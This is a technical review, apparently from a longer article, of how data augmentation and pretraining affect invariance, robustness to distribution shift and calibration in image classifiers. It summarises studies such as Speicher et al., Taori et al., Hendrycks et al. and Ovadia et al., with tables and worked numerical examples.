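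They estimate that making up for mismatched transformations on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 20 times as many images, but their results only narrow the factor to between 4.5 and 22.5. A mismatched network with 4,500 images per class beat a matched one with 200 but lost to a matched one with 1,000. Extra CIFAR images also include new camera angles and backgrounds, and the network may learn some invariance from those.

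The target images in these tests also combine three transformations, often strong ones, such as rotation by any angle or a shift of up to half the image's width, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a shelter whose volunteers tilt their phones slightly.

### Which invariances carry over

Speicher and colleagues next pretrained 18 networks, each with a single type of transformation, and measured their sensitivity on other images. The mildly shifted images contained new objects, while the strongly shifted ones had patterns of random pixels in place of both objects and backgrounds. The table gives average sensitivities for ResNet-18, where a lower value means the network is more invariant.

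| Test images | To the pretraining transformation | To other transformations | Pretrained without transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects (mild shift) | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns (strong shift) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Invariance to the pretraining transformation carried over almost completely to new objects, but less so to real photographs. The advantage over a network pretrained without transformations was 0.25 on the pretraining objects but only 0.07 on CIFAR-10. Speicher and colleagues describe the invariance that remains under shift as medium to high, which seems too strong for this case. The loss varies with the architecture, though, and for VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the advantage fell only from 0.26 to 0.17.

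Training on one transformation hardly improved invariance to the others. On the pretraining objects, a network trained on one transformation was about as sensitive to the other 17 (0.40) as a network trained on none (0.39), and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly more sensitive. The exceptions Speicher and colleagues mention involve related transformations. Training on rotation or shear reduced sensitivity to flips, though training on flips did not reduce sensitivity to rotation or shear, and training on either hue or greyscale reduced sensitivity to the other. This resembles the finding of Mintun and colleagues that augmentations help most against corruptions that look similar to them.

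These results seem more encouraging than those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that invariance transfers poorly from a dataset's common classes to its rare ones. The difference may be that their training data included the rare classes at only a few angles each, so the network could memorise them. In Transforms-2D, every pretraining class had the full range of transformations, and the new objects were not used in pretraining.

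Learning invariance may not require recognisable objects. On CIFAR-10, networks pretrained on random patterns were about as invariant to the transformation used in their pretraining (0.39) as those pretrained on photographs of objects (0.37). Random patterns could only work for transformations that a program can apply to any image. A network can't learn to ignore an animal's pose from them, because they contain no animals.

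### Too few or too many transformations

A developer rarely knows exactly which transformations the new task will involve. Speicher and colleagues built eight nested sets of transformations, with one type in the smallest set and eight in the largest. They pretrained a network on each set and tested each network on all eight. Accuracy was close to 100% if pretraining covered every transformation in the target task, however many unnecessary ones it also included. The more of the target's transformations were missing from pretraining, the further accuracy fell. Three other architectures showed the same pattern.

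This result favours broad augmentation in pretraining, but the test could easily miss a small loss of useful detail. Telling 30 fixed cut-outs apart is so easy that a network could lose some detail and still score nearly 100%. The result may not apply to tasks that depend on the property the network learned to ignore.

### Ignoring what the new task needs

To create such a conflict, Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They could then use each combined picture for two tasks, classifying the photograph or classifying the pasted object, with ten classes in each. They pretrained networks in four ways, froze them, and trained a new final layer for each task. The table shows percentage accuracy on the combined pictures, where guessing would score 10%.

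| Pretraining | Naming the photograph's class | Naming the pasted object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs, naming their class | 89 | 56 |
| Combined pictures, naming the photograph's class | 97 | 15 |
| Combined pictures, naming the object | 13 | 100 |
| Objects on black, naming the object | 28 | 25 |

The network pretrained on plain photographs correctly identified 56% of the pasted objects, although none had appeared in its pretraining. The network pretrained on combined pictures, where the objects appeared throughout but only as a distraction, had learned to discard them. It identified just 15% and was also less sensitive to replacing one object with another (0.08 against 0.21).

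Adding distracting objects to only some of the pretraining photographs was enough to make the features much less useful for identifying the objects. The features kept more information about the objects when they partly predicted the photograph's class. Speicher and colleagues point out that someone could use this effect deliberately to sabotage a pretrained model or to make it harder to adapt to harmful uses.

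Geometric and photometric augmentations carry the same risk, because they treat orientation or colour as irrelevant. The risk is greatest in self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. Contrastive learning, a common form, trains the network to give similar features to two augmented copies of one image and different features to other images, so the augmentations largely determine what the network ignores. For example, telling red cars from yellow ones is hard for a network trained to ignore colour (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*).

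Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, measured the benefit and the harm. They pretrained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet by contrastive learning. One used only spatial augmentations (crops and horizontal flips), another only appearance augmentations (colour changes, greyscale and blur), and the third the usual mixture of both. The first three rows of the table give the similarity between an image's features before and after a change, where 1 means perfect invariance.

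| Test | Usual mixture | Spatial only | Appearance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after rotation by software | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Similarity between real views of an object | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Similarity between real exposures of a scene | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy in naming flowers | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Fit in locating facial landmarks (R²) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The network trained only on appearance changes was very poor at naming flowers, probably because it ignored colour. But it was the best of the three at locating facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, which requires exact positions. Landmark predictions are scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average position. The usual mixture of augmentations has probably become standard because researchers tune it on object recognition, where position seldom matters.

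The first two rows suggest that crops and flips can produce invariance to other geometric changes, including real changes of viewpoint. This goes further than Speicher and colleagues' results. However, Ericsson and Gouk had no contrastive network without augmentation to compare with, so part of the gap may come from the appearance-only network having to rely heavily on position. In the third row, the spatial-only network was the most sensitive to exposure, so there is no sign that spatial augmentation helps with changes in appearance.

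Combining the features of all three networks gave 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on landmarks, but took three times as much computation. Newer methods aim to learn both kinds of feature in a single network. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) warns that strict invariance can discard colour and location, and trains the network to encode the augmentation as well. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) enforces invariance only at the output and trains an intermediate layer to change in step with the image (equivariance).

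Augmentation in supervised training does not necessarily remove geometric information from a network's representations. *SEIS* (2026) introduces separate scores for invariance and equivariance, and compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without affine augmentation. The augmented network had a higher equivariance score in its deeper layers (about 0.62 versus 0.45), which indicates that it preserved more information about how an image had been transformed.

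### Changing the features after pretraining

Speicher and colleagues froze their networks for most experiments because further training would have changed the invariances they wanted to study. Freezing may make pretraining look more important than it is in practice, so they repeated the paired comparison with full fine-tuning after training the new final layer. With 200 target images, about seven per object, the matched synthetic networks were still significantly better. With 2,000 images, the advantage shrank because fine-tuning began to resemble retraining the whole network on the target task, but matched networks still did at least as well as mismatched ones in every case. The right invariances therefore matter most when a developer has few labelled images or a reason to keep the features frozen.

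Frozen features can also be corrected without touching the pretrained weights. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, put a small adapter network $E$ on top of a frozen extractor $F$. Their more successful version makes $s$ random transformed copies $t_k(x)$ of each image $x$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{s+1}\Bigl(\|E(F(x))-F(x)\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{s}\|E(F(t_k(x)))-F(x)\|^2\Bigr)$$

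The first term keeps the features of the original image unchanged. The other terms move the features of each transformed copy towards those of the original.

One experiment tested an adapter on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, using STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Without the adapter, a classifier trained only on upright images had 71% accuracy on arbitrarily rotated ones. With it, accuracy was about 95% on rotated images and 99% on upright ones. A separate adapter for noise raised accuracy on noisy images from 58% to 86%. DINO's frozen features were not invariant to rotation, but they must therefore have kept most of the information needed to recognise a rotated object.

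These are still matched gains, because each adapter was tested on the transformation it was trained on. Eikenberry and colleagues add that training a simple adapter for rotation and translation separately generally does not make it invariant to the two combined. They also acknowledge that one could train the classifier directly on features of rotated images. An adapter's advantage is that other tasks can use the same corrected features.

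Neither study shows how much pretraining augmentation matters for a large modern model. In Transforms-2D, a program generates each class by altering one small cut-out. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they also have little fine detail to preserve or lose. A foundation model's pretraining photographs already include cats of many breeds in many poses and lighting conditions, so augmentation may have less to add.

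### Augmentation choices for foundation models

DINOv2 did not need much of the usual augmentation once the pretraining set was large. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) separated two possible benefits of augmentation, which are supplying more varied images and training the network to ignore the differences between copies. In one version of the training, all crops of an image received the same random colour changes, blur and flips, which kept the variety but removed the pressure to ignore those changes. Compared with the usual training, this lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points with pretraining on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but by only 0.4 points with 142 million images.

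Another version used only fixed-scale crops and DINOv2's usual masking of image patches. When pretrained on 142 million images, its ImageNet score was within about a point of that from the usual training. Moutakanni and colleagues also pretrained both versions on a 14-million-image version of ImageNet and compared them on ten datasets that had not been used to tune DINOv2, including chest X-rays, satellite images and product photographs. The crop-only network did better on eight of the ten and averaged 0.9 points higher across all ten. Its largest gain was 4.8 points on traffic signs, and its largest loss was 3.2 points on logos.

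However, these tests measured performance on ordinary images from each dataset, not on rotated or corrupted versions. Even the crop-only network had some geometric augmentation, because cropping varies an object's position.

Augmentation seems more useful for unusual images. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model similar to CLIP on a fixed set of 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. Adding strong random crops, horizontal flips, and changes of brightness and saturation raised average accuracy over six ImageNet-style tests by 0.7 points. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on ObjectNet, but by only about 0.4 points on average across the other five tests. Bolya and colleagues added all these augmentations together, so we can't tell from the result how much the geometric ones contributed.

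In medical imaging, the best choice of augmentation also depends on the task. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), an analysis of competition entries, finds that spatial augmentation in pretraining was associated with better segmentation, while excessive augmentation was sometimes associated with worse classification. The entries differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

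Tissue slides have no upright direction, so they are a good case for rotation in pretraining. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, rotated tissue images in steps of 15 degrees and compared the features of twelve pathology models. Models pretrained with rotated copies were significantly more invariant. One of their measures was the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space that stayed the same after rotation, which ranged from 53% to 85% across the models. The models also differed in size and training data, so rotation may not explain the whole difference.

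More invariant features need not be the main reason for more stable predictions. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) compared nine tissue models with six general-purpose ones, using quarter turns and mirror images. Feature similarity was almost the same in the two groups (0.953 and 0.942), but the prediction from a single view agreed with the average over all eight views 97.0% of the time for the tissue models and 91.2% for the others.

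This is because a prediction changes only if the features cross the boundary between two classes, and the tissue models kept most images further from it. On a dataset with 31 tissue classes, the spread of the eight views exceeded the distance to the boundary for 9.9% of images with the tissue models and 33.9% with the general-purpose ones. Unlike Speicher and colleagues' sensitivity, the similarity score doesn't account for how far apart unrelated images are, so it may hide some difference in invariance. Even so, a low sensitivity score alone doesn't guarantee stable predictions. Good pretraining may help with tilted photographs simply by separating cats from dogs more clearly.

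## Do the gains reach shifts that arise in real use?

Most of the shifts discussed so far came from a program that rotated, blurred or recoloured ordinary images. The shelter's volunteers will also photograph new breeds, in new rooms and with new phones. In 2020 two groups of researchers asked whether robustness to programmed shifts carries over to natural ones. One found almost no connection, and the other found a clear one for some kinds of shift.

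### The dispute over natural shifts

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts. A network that is more accurate in general usually does better on shifted images too, so they needed a way to separate robustness from accuracy. Among 78 networks trained in the standard way, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00). They therefore credit a method only with accuracy above this trend, which they call effective robustness:

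$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a network's accuracy on familiar images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted ones, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. They fit the trend as a straight line after converting each accuracy $a$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Suppose the trend predicts 68% on shifted images for a network with 80% on familiar ones, and 80% for a network with 90%. A network that scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of +7 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has −4, although it is more accurate on both kinds of image.

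A method can also raise effective robustness by lowering a network's accuracy on familiar images, so the evaluation also measures the change in accuracy on shifted images. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes, often fails to improve accuracy on shifted images. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

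Across networks with some robustness method or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Blur and brightness predicted some natural shifts better than most corruptions did, but training on blurred or brightened images did not make networks substantially more robust to those shifts. Extra training data was the main exception to these poor results, but its benefit was small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a network that also used 300 million unlabelled or loosely labelled images reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

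Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed this with four new datasets:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurred photographs from the website Flickr.
- StreetView StoreFronts has shopfronts in 20 categories, with separate tests for a different year, camera or country.
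- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing, with separate tests for size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom.

The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50. Simulated blur is the average over the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
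| AugMix | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 | not tested | not tested |

The two augmentations together cut the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points. Error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed (7.9% to 8.0%), so higher general accuracy can't explain the gain. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, cut the ImageNet-R error by only 1 point.

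The augmentations also helped on real blur, but much less than on simulated blur. The combination reduced error by about 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur. The gap may be partly because the Flickr photographs are hard to classify for reasons other than blur, which blur robustness would not fix. With only 1,000 photographs, differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

Nothing helped much in France. The networks had trained on shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and their error roughly doubled on French ones. AugMix improved it by 1.3 points and DeepAugment made it worse. Changing the year or the camera hardly mattered for any network. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shopfronts look noticeably different, while they could find no obvious sign of the year or camera in the pictures. (They had to delete each copy of the data after 30 days and tested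 only augmentation on it, so the result says nothing about pretraining.)

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found substantial effective robustness, 11.2 points, when they tested the same combination of augmentations on ImageNet-R. How far such a result generalises is still in dispute. ImageNet-R includes the kinds of paintings and drawings that ImageNet's collectors deliberately excluded, so it mostly changes texture and style, which DeepAugment also distorts. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, and there is little reason to expect its photographs to be unusually blurred or noisy. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations help against corruptions that look similar to them, which would predict both results, though they tested this only on programmed corruptions.

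### Natural changes of size and viewpoint

Neither study isolates geometric augmentation. AugMix combines geometric and photometric operations. The standard ImageNet recipe already includes random crops, so comparisons with a "standard" network measure only what further augmentation adds.

The clothing photographs come closest to a natural test of geometry. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on 48,000 pictures of medium-sized garments, taken from the side or back without zoom. They then changed one of these conditions at a time. The score is mean average precision, which suits pictures with several correct labels and is higher for better models.

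| Training | Familiar conditions | Average of 8 shifts | Small garments | Medium zoom | Garments not being worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 50.5 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 39.4 | 49.0 | 57.3 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 80.8 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

AugMix raised the average score under shift by 2.2 points, but it raised the score under familiar conditions by 2.8, so the gap did not narrow. Pretraining raised both by 3.2 points. AugMix shifts, rotates and shears images but doesn't rescale them, which may be why it did not improve results on small garments. Changes in viewpoint are even harder for any such method to handle, because moving the camera around a jacket reveals parts that were not in the first picture, and no affine map can supply them.

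Random crops can create a shift of their own. Training code usually enlarges a random part of each picture, while test code cuts a fixed square from the centre, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues found in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that fine-tuning with the central crop used in testing could improve accuracy on ObjectNet, even at the same resolution. Choosing the best test resolution also helped most models considerably on ObjectNet, but that choice used the test results, so a developer facing an unknown shift would have to guess.

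### How much comes from pretraining and how much from augmentation

Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 39 models on 23 robustness measures and 19 transfer tasks. In a separate experiment, they varied the amount of pretraining data, the length of pretraining and model size. Going from 1 million images and 112,000 training steps to 13 million images and ten times as many steps cut the error under shift by 20 to 30%. A larger model cut it by a further 5 to 20%. These reductions are relative, so a cut of 20 to 30% would lower an error of 50% to between 35 and 40%. The researchers did not estimate the effect of augmentation separately.

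More pretraining also made their networks less sensitive to geometry. The test images showed 614 cut-out objects pasted onto nature scenes at different positions, sizes and angles. With a larger pretraining set, accuracy varied less with each of these, and the effect was stronger in the larger model. Among object sizes, small ones covering 10 to 20% of the picture gained the most accuracy. Pretraining can therefore provide some of the robustness that geometric augmentation is meant to teach.

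A much larger comparison, by Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. They describe each image $x$ by attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, such as the species of an animal and the location of the camera, and write the distribution of the data as

$$p(y^1,\dots,y^K, x) = p(y^1,\dots,y^K)\; p(x \mid y^1,\dots,y^K)$$

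A shift changes the first factor, how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not the second, how an image looks given its attributes. For the shelter, the attributes might be species, tilt and room. If every training photograph is upright, rotated copies supply the missing tilts, because software rotation imitates how a picture changes with tilt, but they can't supply images from a missing room.

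Wiles and colleagues created three kinds of shift by choosing which combinations of labels and attributes to include in training. In the first, an attribute was misleadingly correlated with the label; in the second, some attribute values were rare; and in the third, some were absent. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best when values were rare and was among the best methods when they were absent. The standard ImageNet augmentation, built mainly on crops and flips, generally helped in all three cases. A learned augmentation, which uses a generative model to change one attribute of an image and keep the rest, worked best against misleading attributes.

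Results varied widely between datasets around these averages. Changing colours was essential on two sets of simple coloured shapes but harmful on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. Results could also depend on which label was being predicted. On a set of coloured shapes, methods differed in how well they classified shapes in a colour absent from training, but all of them predicted the colour of an unfamiliar shape almost perfectly.

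Pretraining did best on the four of the six datasets that are artificial or laboratory images, but it was not reliably useful on the two natural ones. When a hospital was missing from training, augmentation or a method that removes information about the hospital from the features did best. Networks of a different design did best on iWildCam, which consists of photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras.

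The pretrained network used for these two datasets, a ResNet-50, may have been the problem. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with five training methods on five datasets, producing 1,330 models in total. The table compares the effect of adding augmentation with that of choosing a different pretrained network.

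| Dataset and shift | Default network, no augmentation | Default network, augmentation | Seven networks, all with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: misleading backgrounds | 63.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 to 88.5 |
| FMoW: satellite images by world region | 34.8 | 34.8 | 34.5 to 39.1 |
| Camelyon17: new hospital | 70.8 | 82.0 | 85.5 to 93.9 |
| iWildCam: new cameras | 32.0 | 32.2 | 28.4 to 40.9 |
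| DomainNet: new image style | not given | not given | 40.9 to 49.8 |

The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for iWildCam, which uses macro F1, a measure that weights rare and common species equally. For Waterbirds and FMoW, the score is for the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found that augmentation made a large difference on two of the four datasets where they measured it and almost none on the other two. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the shift is simulated by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Liu and colleagues also balanced the training batches so that rare combinations of bird and background appeared as often as common ones, which helps the worst-performing group even without augmentation. If the unaugmented network was trained without this balancing, crops and flips may account for only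 part of the gain. On Camelyon17, accuracy varied by about 7 points between repeated runs, with or without augmentation, so the 11-point gain is also uncertain.

The choice of pretrained network made a difference of 5 to 13 points on every dataset. An ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was the worst of the seven networks on Camelyon17 and the second worst on iWildCam. This could explain why pretraining looked unhelpful to Wiles and colleagues on the same two datasets, but Liu and colleagues can't confirm it because they had no network without pretraining for comparison.

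No pretrained network was best on every dataset either. One trained to fill in hidden parts of images was the best of the seven on satellite images and close to the best on tissue slides, but the worst on wild animals. Liu and colleagues suggest that slides and satellite images consist of fine detail spread over the whole picture, while recognising an animal depends more on what a network learns about objects from labelled pretraining.

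All of these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, and the gains from pretraining have since become much larger. Before any fine-tuning, the large CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues tested was only about 3 points less accurate on natural shifts than on ImageNet. But what counts as a shift is less clear for such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem earlier with a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its error on ImageNet-R was only 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same design without that pretraining, but Instagram contains many drawings and paintings of the same objects.

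Augmentation can still help at this scale. In Bolya and colleagues' 2025 model, stronger augmentation helped most on ObjectNet, a dataset with a natural shift that includes unusual viewpoints.

### Why rankings change with severity

The best method for a mild shift can do poorly under a severe one. Kumar and colleagues, for example, found that full fine-tuning beat linear probing when the shift was tiny but did worse on average. This is hard to study with natural datasets because each covers only one or a few severities, and nobody knows how to place severities from different datasets on a common scale.

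Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, generated images with a diffusion model, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They drew the training images from one region of these lists and the test images from another, and defined the intensity of the shift as

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{supp}(p_{\mathrm{train}}) \cap \mathrm{supp}(p_{\mathrm{shift}})|}{|\mathrm{supp}(p_{\mathrm{shift}})|}$$

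where $\mathrm{supp}$ is the region a distribution covers. If 60% of the test region lies inside the training region, the intensity is 0.4. Real images don't come with such regions, so they also use a measure that needs only the images: the distance from each test image to its nearest training image, averaged over the test set.

For many networks, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as this distance grew, so the ranking of two networks can reverse if their starting accuracies and slopes differ. For example, if one network starts at 95% and loses 3 points per unit of distance, while another starts at 90% and loses 1 point, the first is more accurate up to a distance of 2.5 and less accurate beyond it. A benchmark that tests only one severity would miss this reversal.

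On one of the shifts that Friedman and Chowers tested, RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen geometric and photometric operations, raised every network's accuracy on the training distribution and slowed the drop in accuracy as the shift became more severe. Augmentation was therefore the better choice at every severity of that shift. Accuracy still dropped by around 10% from the training distribution to the shifted ones, although the images looked much the same to a person. The ranking of methods is more likely to change with severity when a method gives up some accuracy on familiar images to gain robustness. In the study by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, training on images repainted in the style of artworks raised the error on ordinary photographs by 1 point and lowered it on ImageNet-R by more than 5.

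Doubling the number of training images from the same region had almost no effect on robustness. Similarly, when Taori and colleagues trained on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind don't seem to be enough, and the larger pretraining sets that did help also contained new kinds of images.

The generated shifts follow directions in a diffusion model's random numbers, which have no obvious counterpart in the world, such as a new camera or a new hospital. A developer therefore learns little from a steep slope about which real change to worry about.

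### Pollen under a microscope

Field studies test the remedies on one real shift at a time. In *Geometric Data Augmentations to Mitigate Distribution Shifts in Pollen Classification*, Cao and Saukh (2023) used images from an inexpensive automatic station that photographs pollen grains. They trained on 7,009 images of pollen collected from known trees and grasses, and tested on 16,494 images of pollen that the station had captured from the air over ten weeks. The airborne grains differed in orientation, lighting and dryness, and accuracy on them was about 20 to 25% lower.

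The augmentations in the title are not geometric in the usual sense, because they don't move any pixels. They are two filters that emphasise a grain's outline and inner structure:

- The Tenengrad filter replaces each pixel with the strength of the change in brightness around it, $G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$, where $G_x$ measures change from left to right and $G_y$ from top to bottom.
- The ImageToSketch filter divides a grey version of the image by a blurred copy of itself, then raises the contrast and cleans up small specks, which leaves something like a pencil drawing.

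This might help with lighting because the first filter's output, $G_x$, stays the same when every pixel brightens by the same amount. The filter multiplies the three pixels to the right of a position by 3, 10 and 3, does the same on the left with negative signs, and adds the results. At an edge between brightness 60 on the left and 100 on the right, $G_x$ is 16 × 40 = 640. Brightening the whole picture by 30 changes the two sides to 90 and 130, and $G_x$ is still 640. A rotated copy, by contrast, keeps the lighting of the original.

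Cao and Saukh applied the filters to a random share of the training images and fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on the field images reached 82 to 88%, 5 to 14% better than with other augmentations, including small rotations and shifts combined with colour changes. Their training with the filters also included rotations, shifts, flips and a central crop. The ordinary recipe lacked the flips and crop, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the filters.

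Much of the gain may come from one class, birch pollen, which made up 7% of the training images but 25% of the field images. Accuracy on birch rose by up to 60% with one network. If the 60% is in percentage points, birch alone would raise that network's overall accuracy by 15 points, slightly more than the largest overall gain in the study.

A further experiment supports the idea that shape matters. Pollen shrivels when dry, and soaking it in glycerine restores its shape. On dry grains of three kinds, every method did little better than guessing, averaging 38% accuracy. On fully soaked grains, the networks trained with the filters reached up to 87%, and their advantage over the others grew as the grains recovered their shape.

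Rotation and flipping alone did worst of the augmentations on the study's two indirect measures, one of which was the ratio of field accuracy to accuracy on held-out training images. This fits the account of Wiles and colleagues, since lighting and dryness were major parts of the shift and rotation imitates neither. Cao and Saukh regard their filters as specific to low-contrast images of similar objects, so other fields can reuse the method of studying the shift first and choosing an augmentation to suit it, rather than the filters themselves.

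### Peach leaves in an orchard

When a developer can label some images from the place of use, fine-tuning on them is the more direct remedy. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained 14 ImageNet-pretrained networks on 1,366 leaves from public photographs, then tested the networks on leaves from a commercial orchard in south-eastern Spain. Macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.21 on average, and 12 of the 14 networks got worse.

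All 14 networks had been trained with geometric augmentation (rotations of up to 10 degrees, mild crops, flips and small shifts) and slight colour changes. Augmentation and pretraining together did not prevent the loss. Augmentation may have reduced it, but the study cannot measure any reduction because it included no networks trained without augmentation.

Fine-tuning the whole network on images of orchard leaves recovered the lost performance. Training only a new head on frozen features was insufficient in nearly all cases. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that freezing the features was safer under shift on average, but they fine-tuned only on unshifted images. In the orchard study, the training images came from the orchard itself, so the features could adapt to the test conditions.

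The best network reached 94.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.93 in the orchard, but the evidence is thin because only about a fifth of the 180 orchard leaves were for testing. An accuracy of 94.59% corresponds to 35 correct answers out of 37, and one more mistake would lower it by almost 3 points. Macro F1 is even more sensitive to single mistakes because it gives each of the four classes equal weight. Only seven of the 180 leaves showed damage from chewing insects, so one or two test leaves probably determine a quarter of the score.

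## Does augmentation make a classifier's confidence more trustworthy under shift?

Augmentation will not remove every error on unfamiliar images, so the shelter also needs a classifier that becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that, for a long time, most calibration studies tested methods only on familiar images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured calibration on shifted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

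One study trained a small convolutional network on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated or translated by increasing amounts. It compared this network with the same network after temperature scaling, and with several methods that average predictions over many sets of weights. Accuracy fell similarly for all of them, but their Brier scores diverged because some methods stayed confident while making more mistakes. Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on ordinary digits, but nearly every other method except the uncorrected network did better on shifted ones. The method that did best under large shifts learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but it was also the least confident and the least often confidently wrong.

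Ovadia and colleagues then tested larger networks on 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images (16 types of corruption at five intensities). The table gives the median and quartiles of ECE over these versions. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starts.

| Test images and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
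| CIFAR-10, single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

All these networks were trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, so the usual geometric augmentation is not enough to keep confidence in line with accuracy on corrupted images. It may still help somewhat, but the study included no photograph classifier trained without it for comparison.

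### Fewer errors or lower confidence

Augmentation could improve calibration by correcting errors without changing confidence, or by lowering confidence without changing the errors. A large network usually learns to classify every training image correctly, and after that it can reduce its loss only by becoming more confident. Augmentation plausibly lowers confidence because transformed copies are harder to fit, so some training errors remain and the loss penalises high confidence on them.

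Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier labels 100 tilted photographs, all with the same confidence, and gets 70 right. The table compares two ways of halving its ECE.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before augmentation | 70% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Fewer errors | 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Lower confidence | 70% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.44 |

ECE is the same in the last two rows, but the Brier score is better when the classifier makes fewer errors because the refinement term, $a(1-a)$, falls from 0.21 to 0.16. Lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves that term at 0.21, because the shelter still can't tell which 30 answers to check.

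Many papers report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

$$\text{change in ECE} = \text{change in confidence} - \text{change in accuracy}$$

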